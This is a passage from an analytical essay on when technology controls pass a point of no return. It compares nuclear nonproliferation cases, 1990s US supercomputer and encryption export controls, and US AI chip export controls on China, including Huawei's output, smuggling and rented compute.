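In all four countries, the government agreed to disarm. The intervention that worked was helping a willing government and checking the result. This can remain possible for decades when the arsenal is small, but it cannot disarm a government that wants to keep its bombs. Such a government can hide material, refuse inspections and threaten retaliation, as North Korea has done. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has also made it harder to persuade other governments that they would be safe after disarming.

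A change of government could make a country willing to give up its nuclear weapons, as the end of apartheid shows. But outsiders can rarely control when a government changes, so someone estimating a point of no return should not treat South Africa's decision to disarm as evidence that prevention can wait.

### How the time ran out

| Programme | Option that closed | When | Did people know at the time? |
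|---|---|---|---|
| China | A strike before the first bomb | October 1964 | Yes, though analysts expected the test later |
| Pakistan | Using aid to prevent a bomb | Disputed, between 1979 and 1990 | Officials saw Pakistan crossing their limits |
| North Korea | Keeping the stored plutonium under observation | Early 2003 | Yes |
| Iran | An Israeli strike able to destroy the underground plants without American help | Unknown, before June 2025 | Israel warned of it from 2011 but kept moving the date |

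Better intelligence would not have been enough to change most of these outcomes. American officials knew a great deal about Pakistan's programme and watched North Korea expel international inspectors. Analysts did misjudge the date of China's test, and the United States learned of North Korea's enrichment effort only after it had begun. Errors about Iran were often in the opposite direction, with repeated predictions of a bomb that did not arrive.

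The more common problem was that governments had higher priorities. The Reagan administration wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and the George W. Bush administration was occupied with Iraq. Someone calculating a latest starting date should add such delays to the lead time. If sanctions take two years to work, but a government won't impose them for five years because it needs the target country's help in a war, the lead time is seven years.

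Governments can also become more willing to act as a threat grows. Brewer argues that Iran's progress towards a bomb helped to provoke the attack it was meant to deter. Governments may therefore be most willing to intervene late in a weapons programme, when some options have already closed.

These four cases make prevention look harder than it is, because programmes that ended early attract less attention. In 1988, the United States made Taiwan shut down a reactor and stop work that could have led to a bomb, after a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA defected. American officials had learned of the work early, Taiwan depended on the United States for its security, and the United States did not need Taiwan's help in a war. The United States also had intelligence about Pakistan's programme and some leverage over Pakistan, but it gave priority to the Afghan war.

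## US export controls on supercomputers and encryption in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States tried to control exports of supercomputers and encryption software, which private companies wanted to sell worldwide. Supercomputers can help a government design weapons, and encryption software can hide its messages from American intelligence agencies. Both were spreading for commercial reasons, so officials had to keep asking whether control was still possible. For supercomputers, they paid for a study that set out an explicit test to answer this question.

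Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed approval to export almost any computer to a communist country, and those countries rarely obtained Western supercomputers covertly. Personal computers made this rule unworkable, because manufacturers in many countries were producing millions of small machines that anyone could buy. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first of them for export, including the IBM PC-XT. From then on, it had to keep revising the line between computers it could and could not control.

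### A test with two bounds

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, began with three conditions for export controls on computers. Some important military problems must require powerful computers, hostile countries must have the skills to work on those problems, and governments must be able to keep track of the computers. The first two conditions are needed to justify a control, and the third is needed to make it work.

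The study measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a rating that officials calculate from a machine's hardware. It then looked for two bounds:

- The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot keep from a determined buyer. If the countries of concern already have something better, that sets the bound instead.
- The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding military application that is still out of those countries' reach.

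A licensing threshold makes sense between the lower and upper bounds. If it is below the lower bound, companies need licences for machines that buyers can get anyway. If it is above the upper bound, the government lets buyers have an application it could have denied them.

Let L(t) be the lower bound at time t and A the least computing power that an application needs. Export controls can deny that application only while L(t) < A. L rises as computers improve, while A stays the same or falls as better algorithms do the same job with less computing. Each application therefore has its own point of no return, when L reaches A, and the control remains viable as long as at least one application worth denying needs more computing power than L. New applications with high computing needs can also appear, so the control can remain viable after all the government's original reasons for it are gone.

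A is hard to measure because engineers usually want a bigger computer and rarely ask how small a one they could manage with. The researchers asked some of them this question and found that a country could design an aircraft like the F-22 fighter without a supercomputer. A also depends on how soon the result is needed, since a weather forecast is useless if it arrives after the battle.

### What makes a computer uncontrollable

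Goodman and colleagues judged controllability by several features of a computer and its market:

- **Numbers.** A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.
- **Size.** The largest computers needed special rooms, power supplies and liquid cooling. A buyer could move a desktop or rack machine without attracting attention.
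- **Price.** Many university and company departments could buy a machine from their own budgets if it was below about half a million dollars, which made the market much larger.
- **Sales channels.** Supercomputer makers usually sold directly to the user and sent their own staff to maintain the machine. Workstation makers sold through dealers, and often did not know who the final buyer was.
- **Age.** Within two or three years, owners began to resell their machines.
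- **Ease of upgrading.** A buyer could order a small machine that needed no special licence and add processors later. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics computer sold for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen.

Foreign supply could also raise the lower bound. India had built parallel computers from Western chips, partly because American export conditions made imported supercomputers expensive and awkward to use. China and Russia had similar projects. But by 1995, ordinary Western workstations with several processors had overtaken most or all of these machines, so American products now set the bound.

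Clusters of linked workstations were a harder case. Nobody could control their parts, but data moved between the machines ten to a hundred times less efficiently than inside a supercomputer. Clusters worked well when each machine could work on its own share of a problem, but badly when the machines constantly had to exchange results. The researchers therefore left clusters out of the lower bound, and this omission later became the control's main weakness.

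They acknowledged that "uncontrollable" is a matter of degree that depends on how much effort people will tolerate. A government willing to pay for more inspectors could control more machines, so the lower bound partly marks a soft closure. To get dates, they assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable two years after its first deliveries.

### The results in 1995

The lower bound in mid-1995 was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. The study projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military applications, including processing some radar images, needed at least around 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including weather forecasts precise enough for military operations, needed at least around 10,000.

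A threshold just under 7,000 was therefore viable, but only for about two years. If the lower bound grew steadily between the projected figures, it would pass 10,000 in 1998. This estimate assumed that machines became uncontrollable two years after the first deliveries. If it took only one year, about half of the remaining time was already gone. Goodman and colleagues thought some models might become uncontrollable that quickly, and recommended a new review at least every twelve months.

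Many applications were already beyond any control. A large share of military research and the computing for a basic nuclear weapon needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Officials had long justified the control by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, but the researchers concluded that neither was still a legitimate reason for it. Governments might still be able to deny a country other things it needed, such as manufacturing technology.

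### How the thresholds rose

In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers. Exports to close allies needed no licence, and exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea were essentially prohibited. The main dispute was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the level in MTOPS above which a sale to these countries needed a licence. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces most of the changes to this level. The 1994 figure is the general definition of a supercomputer at the time.

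| Date of change or announcement | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold for civilian buyers stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose to about 27 times that level over the next two and a half years. Computers did not improve in such jumps, so the table reflects political decisions more than it reflects the lower bound.

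The civilian threshold of 1996 matched the Stanford study's suggestion, just below the group of applications at 7,000 MTOPS. But the military threshold, at 2,000 MTOPS, covered machines that the study considered uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to auditors why they had chosen it.

The two thresholds also required exporters to work out whether a buyer was military, which is difficult in China. From January 1996 to September 1997, companies sold China 77 high-performance computers without individual licences, according to testimony in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. Another reached a Chinese military research institute, but the United States recovered it. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to announce such sales in advance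 and officials to check the computers after delivery. By January 2002, officials had a backlog of about 700 checks in China.

### The auditors' objections

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, thought the Stanford study was too weak a basis for the 1996 decision. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for calling computers uncontrollable without empirical evidence. The study said the cost of control was no longer tolerable but did not estimate that cost. It also did not assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, although it was supposed to. The study's principal author replied that the government had not collected the necessary data. In a later report, *Export Controls: National Security Risks and Revisions to Controls on Computers*, GAO added that no law or regulation defined "uncontrollable" or "widely available",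 so it could not assess decisions that relied on those terms.

GAO also found few foreign suppliers. American companies dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. GAO concluded that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions. The study expected American machines to leak through dealers and second-hand sales, so the scarcity of foreign suppliers is weaker evidence against it than it seems. But if most of the machines were American, how many leaked depended on how hard the United States tried to stop them. GAO was therefore right to ask what better enforcement would have cost.

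In 2000, the US General Accounting Office (GAO) declared the export control ineffective because people could link computers into clusters. Its report *Export Controls* says people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) from readily available parts, while a single machine needed a licence above 28,000 MTOPS. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said that experts in China and India knew how to build clusters, though running one was harder than building it.

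In 2002 the auditors made the opposite complaint about the Bush administration, which had raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS because it expected ten named companies to be selling computers of about that power by early that year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that by May only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine. Some of the others cited a lack of software or demand. The computer industry had supplied the forecast and warned that foreign competitors would capture the Chinese market if the threshold stayed where it was. But Japan, the other main exporter, had sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. The administration had acted on a deadline that was false, or at least premature.

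The State Department replied that the missing machines didn't matter, because countries could build clusters instead. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful computer. Both points can be true if the control no longer kept computing power from a determined government but still made it slower and more awkward to use. Goodman and colleagues had counted such delays among the benefits of export controls. Nobody measured the delays, so it is hard to say whether the control was still worth keeping in 2002.

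### How well the projections held

When the follow-up to the Stanford study came out in 1998, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration said that the 1995 predictions had proved correct. The only prediction it mentioned was that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. That threshold was much easier to meet than the study's actual projection of about 7,500 MTOPS.

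Later evidence supports the direction of the projection but not its exact dates. By 2002 a single Intel Itanium chip delivered about 6,500 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000. By then, ordinary shops sold computers at the level the study had wanted to protect in 1995. If clusters count, the projection of 16,000 by the end of the decade was far too low, since some clusters had reached four times that by 1999. No one knows whether ordinary multiprocessor machines became uncontrollable in 1997, as the study projected, because nobody recorded how many reached the countries of concern. When GAO asked government agencies for evidence that those countries had upgraded American machines beyond the permitted level, the agencies had none.

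The export control on supercomputers did not collapse in 1997. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) still considered it viable, although much weaker than before. They found many military applications, but few that were at once extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled. The option to control exports was closing one application at a time, so the policy did not fail in any single year.

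### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The strength of a well-designed system depends on the length of the key in bits, because an eavesdropper may have to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in about 13 days, but would need about 2,300 years for a 56-bit key.

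US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export ordinary software with keys of up to 40 bits, which US intelligence agencies could break. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to most other customers. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days with borrowed computer time. By early 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley could break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

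In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that used strong encryption to protect email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version to produce a legal copy outside the United States.

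Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. A district judge agreed, and an appeals panel upheld the ruling two to one in May 1999.

The government relaxed its encryption export controls in steps. In 1996 it offered to allow exports with 56-bit keys if companies developed a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. Later that year, the government dropped the key recovery condition. New rules in January 2000 let companies export retail encryption products of any strength after a single review, except to a few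 embargoed countries. Programmers could put source code online if they notified the government.

### What ended the encryption controls

Because encryption software could be copied, after 1991 the United States could no longer keep strong encryption from a foreign government, criminal or dissident who was determined to use it. By the two-bound test, the control had no viable threshold left. It lasted nine more years, however, and still had an effect because most people used whatever encryption came with their software. The goal of denying strong encryption to determined users therefore had an earlier point of no return than the goal of keeping ordinary foreign messages readable.

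Foreign products threatened the second goal. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. A foreign bank could buy one of these instead of a weakened American product. The count doesn't show how many customers switched, but it gave American companies a strong argument that the rules cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone.

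The courts put pressure on the government but did not force the final change. The White House announced the new policy on 16 September 1999. Two weeks later, the appeals court withdrew its decision in Bernstein's favour so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government issued the new rules before that panel reached a decision. Another federal judge had already rejected a similar challenge in 1996. Bernstein's case concerned source code, whereas companies mainly wanted to sell finished products.

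Commercial pressure best explains why the change came when it did. Online shopping and banking were growing quickly and needed strong encryption. By 1999 more than half of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls, over the objections of the FBI and the intelligence agencies. The administration gave the companies most of what they wanted before the House could vote. Copying and foreign products had made the companies' case much stronger, but the government had tolerated both for years before it relaxed the controls.

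The rules did lasting harm to security. Many websites kept supporting the weak keys in exported software so they could communicate with it, and some still did in 2015, fifteen years after the limit ended. That year, researchers discovered that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using those keys.

### Chips and model files

AI training chips resemble the computers that Goodman and colleagues called uncontrollable. They are small, companies sell them in large numbers through server makers and other middlemen, and owners can resell them. A control on these chips would have failed long ago if one smuggled chip were enough to defeat it.

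But developers of the most advanced models buy these chips by the tens of thousands. A training run that takes about a month on 100,000 H100s would take about eight years on 1,000 smuggled ones. In the 1990s, a single computer above the threshold could be enough for a military application. With AI chips, when the option closes depends on how many chips a developer can bring together. The current American controls on AI chips for China can therefore still prevent a large training run after a leak that would have defeated the supercomputer controls.

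Other differences make AI chips harder to control. Clusters were a poor substitute for a supercomputer in 1995, but AI developers now design their training around thousands of linked chips. A limit on each chip's performance is weaker if a buyer can make up for it with more chips. Algorithmic progress also weakens the control. If it halved the compute needed every year, the eight-year run on 1,000 chips would take one year for a developer who started three years later. In the terms of the Stanford test, A falls while L rises, so the two meet sooner than a forecast based on hardware alone would suggest.

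Like PGP, a trained AI model is a file, and export rules cannot recall copies that have already spread. Foreign programmers could write their own encryption software from published mathematics with little more than a personal computer, but to produce a comparable model from a published description, they would also need the chips to train it. Chip controls can therefore delay foreign substitutes for a model, which was not possible for PGP.

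Hardware still limits how a model can be used after it has been copied. Unlike PGP, which ran on any home computer, the largest models need data-centre chips, and serving millions of users takes a great many of them. A government that steals such a model but has few chips can use it only on a small scale. Small-scale use may still be enough to defeat a control meant to keep the model from helping with a single cyberattack or weapon design.

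## Controls on the sale of AI chips to China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the memory and machines that Chinese companies need to make their own. One of the controls' purposes, and the one considered here, is to leave Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this first among the aims of the 2022 rules.

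Chinese developers can get around the controls by using Chinese chips, smuggling foreign ones, or renting chips in data centres abroad. The supply of Chinese chips depends on high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines. These five quantities are the closing variables, and they have not all moved in the same direction.

### Which chips China could buy

The 2022 rules covered only chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, slowed the connections and kept selling to China. In October 2023 the US government tightened the limits, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20, to comply.

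The Trump administration changed direction more often. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and would pay the government 25% of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 does more than six times as many operations a second as the H20.

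The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the formal rule in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), capped a product's shipments to China at half of its shipments to American users. Buyers also had to keep out unauthorised remote users.

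Nvidia itself made the latest reversal. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them even though the US government still allowed it.

| Date | What changed | Best Nvidia AI chip legally on sale in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | A800, later H800 (slower connections) |
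| October 2023 | Tighter limits | H20 |
| April 2025 | Government stops H20 sales | None of this class |
| July 2025 | Government allows H20 sales again | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences | H200 |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping | None of this class |

Policy on other countries was just as unsteady. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. By June 2026 it had not issued a replacement (Holland & Knight, 2026). Meanwhile, companies were unsure whether they needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

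Renting chips was a larger gap in the controls. BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company could legally train a model in Malaysia on chips that it was not allowed to buy. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise) describes the House of Representatives' 369 to 22 vote in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still gathering information on these rentals in August. The Chinese developer Moonshot had drawn attention to them with its model Kimi K3.

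A remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. About 760 H100s reach that threshold, and they would need about 11 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

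### What Chinese factories can make

The research group Epoch AI has published detailed estimates of output at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

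Huawei's computing output this year is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks 6% is about the most it could be. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 has a rated speed almost seven times that of the Ascend 950, and next year Nvidia's best chip should be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of the chip idle.

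Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms collected more than ten million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. About a third of this year's Ascend chips use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and half use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can already make in large numbers.

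CXMT, China's main memory maker, used 5,000 silicon wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025, and analysts expect it to use 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. But if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would be little higher than this year's. The export control on HBM is therefore only now starting to have its full effect, two years after it began.

The limit should ease by 2030. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls optimistic, Huawei produces 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Nvidia's output will probably have grown further by 2030.

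Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, are a longer-lasting constraint. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced ones, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so they use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Their best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Nvidia will use for its next chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce advanced machines of its own until after 2030. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

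Satellite images provide a partial check on these figures. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on how much power the buildings could use, judged from the number and type of cooling units, and on which chips were probably inside, judged from Huawei's sales. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

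Even so, 81,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of their top speed could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Colossus 2 could do fourteen times as much computation in that time. Horinger is evidence that the controls are working if their goal is to keep Chinese developers well behind American ones, but that they have already failed if the goal is to keep Chinese developers from training a model with 10^26 FLOP at all.

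### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers don't report their sales, so analysts look for discrepancies in other records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China records the country of origin, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. But servers that went through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000–450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The paper found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 from public statistics alone.

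Using customs data and private sources, Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power to run roughly a million H100s, so smugglers may have brought in more computing power than Huawei will produce this year. The estimate could be far from the true total, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers and outsiders cannot check the private data. Smuggling would still matter unless the estimate were too high by a very large factor.

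Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. One company, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, and American officials also suspect it of smuggling. The rented share is especially uncertain because, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out, cloud providers did not publish how much compute Chinese customers used.

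*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres outside China, and that this access was vital for training Kimi K3. Moonshot has since abandoned a $150 million deal to use chips in Indonesia.

Rented access is much easier to take away than smuggled hardware. A data centre in Malaysia can close a customer's account in a day, but a smuggled chip keeps working until it breaks or becomes obsolete. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues, about AI governance in general, that governments can track new chips from a few factories more easily than chips already in circulation. The November rule could therefore reopen an option that seemed to be closing, if BIS enforces it.

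The controls still have gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia has promised to make companies that rent out its chips verify their users' identities and locations. The company announced this the day before its chief executive was due to begin a series of congressional hearings, so it is too early to say how strictly it will apply the policy.

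### Do the controls hasten their own end?

Critics argue that the controls create a Chinese chip industry that will make the controls useless. The commercial version of this argument is that American restrictions leave Chinese chipmakers a market they could not have won in open competition. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, thinks this will help them more than subsidies did.

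The technical form of the argument is more persuasive. Developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and they discover the chips' flaws as they work. Huawei can then improve its software and design better chips, which attracts more developers. Epoch AI considers this feedback loop plausible but still at an early stage, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

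DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Inference is easier to move to new hardware than training, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei designed the two versions of the Ascend 950 for different stages of inference. But there are signs of progress on training too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's report that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

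Supporters of the controls reply that extra demand cannot help Huawei much at the moment, because it already sells everything it can make. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has postponed sales abroad for this reason. Huawei's output depends on memory and lithography, and the controls restrict both.

The disagreement can be put as a comparison. Let N(t) be the computing power that the controls keep out of China in year t, after allowing for smuggling and renting. Let G(t) be the extra computing power that Chinese factories produce that year because of the controls. The controls reduce China's supply in that year as long as

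G(t) < N(t)

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, offers a possible figure for N. It finds that the sale of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so N would be about three million H100-equivalents.

For G, the assumption most favourable to the critics is that China would make no AI chips without the controls. Huawei would produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese HBM. Epoch AI assumes that other Chinese designers will get about a third of CXMT's HBM by then, which could bring the national total to roughly 1.5 million. If N is still three million, the controls would halve China's new supply in 2028 even if they caused all of that production.

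By 2030 the critics could be right. Huawei's 12–18 million H100-equivalents in the optimistic scenario would be several times N, unless N had also grown. But China would have made many of those chips even without the controls. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also describes a government determined to secure its own supply.

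N is also uncertain because Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, according to a New York Times report that Parekh cites. If Beijing would have kept most American chips out anyway, the controls have little effect on China's chip supply or on the growth of its own industry. Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter would amount to about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, a small fraction of the three million a year in the example. These sales are weak evidence of what Chinese companies would buy if both governments let them.

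The value of the controls also depends on when computing power matters most. If AI systems that can transform an economy or a military arrive before 2030, the controls will have denied China chips in the decisive years, which may outweigh the disadvantage of a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035. If such systems arrive in the late 2030s, the United States may have given up its hold on the Chinese market too early. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to surpass people in one field after another, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping the controls. Neither Anthropic nor Nvidia is neutral, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

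### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The on-and-off sales of H20s and H200s are a natural test of whether the controls drive Chinese investment in domestic chips. If they do, companies should have scaled back their plans for domestic chips when American ones were on sale and expanded them again when sales stopped. These changes might show up in Huawei's order backlog, or in the construction plans of CXMT and of SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors. They won't show up in Huawei's shipments, because Huawei sells all the chips it makes.

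The rental rule provides another test from February 2027. If Chinese developers soon train leading models entirely on Ascend chips, the feedback loop that critics describe is operating. If they delay their models or train smaller ones, the controls are still delaying China's progress. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* suggests an outcome in between, in which developers train on domestic chips but pay more for the same result.

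The gap between the best American and Chinese models is a less reliable guide. In September, two months before the rental rule, American companies began a much stricter crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Parekh reports that in October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the gap could grow from 3–6 months to nine months if distillation became impossible. A wider gap in 2027 could therefore be due to either the rental rule or the crackdown. Comparing Moonshot, which depended on rented chips, with Chinese developers that have more chips at home would be more informative.

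### Which effect ends first

The controls can slow the training of China's best models, limit how many AI systems China can run, and give American negotiators something to offer. The effect on training will probably end first. A developer needs many chips for a training run, but only for a few months, and a government can direct scarce chips to its best developers. Huawei's output this year would fill about eleven sites the size of Horinger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that China would match American models in 2025 despite having far fewer chips, and the estimate from DeepSeek puts the gap at a few months. Algorithmic progress also weakens the controls' effect on training.

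The effect on the number of AI systems should last much longer. If Nvidia's and Huawei's chips from 2026 all ran copies of the same model, Nvidia's could run about 26 copies for every copy on Huawei's. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, and Huawei compares better with Nvidia on bandwidth. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that chips with Chinese HBM would supply only 3.2% as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2028. This shortage limits how many people and businesses China's AI companies can serve and how many AI agents they can assign to research.

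The controls are harder to assess as a bargaining chip. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that governments used to change export controls only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and never as a concession. That is no longer true. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the return of Nvidia sales in 2025 to China's shipments of critical materials. After Trump met Xi Jinping that October, the US government suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Federal Register, 2025). Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the rental rule came just before another Trump–Xi meeting, which also suggests bargaining. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule, according to BIS (2026).

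An offer to sell chips is worth little while Beijing is turning them away. The closure is soft, because Beijing could change its mind if China's chip shortage gets worse. An offer of HBM or lithography machines would be worth more, since Chinese factories cannot replace them soon, but it would also weaken the controls' other effects more. If the United States later withdraws a licence, it still cannot take back the chips or machines already sold.

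The dates below are rough estimates based on the figures above.

| Goal | When the controls stop achieving it |
|---|---|
| Prevent any Chinese training run of 10^26 FLOP | Already past |
| Keep the best Chinese model at least a year behind | Not achieved now, but possible again if smuggling, renting and distillation all become much harder |
| Keep Huawei's yearly computing output below a tenth of Nvidia's | 2030 at the earliest, probably later |
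| Offer finished chips as a concession | Weak now, but could recover |

New controls also need time to take effect. The control on HBM took about two years because Chinese companies had stockpiled so much beforehand. For renting, the delay is of a different kind, with thirteen months between the House vote and the deadline for existing data centres. If Chinese suppliers could replace some other foreign component by 2030, and buyers had a two-year stockpile, a control on that component would have to start before 2028 to have any effect. If officials discussed the control publicly for a year first, buyers would have time to build a larger stockpile.

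## Keeping model weights from spreading

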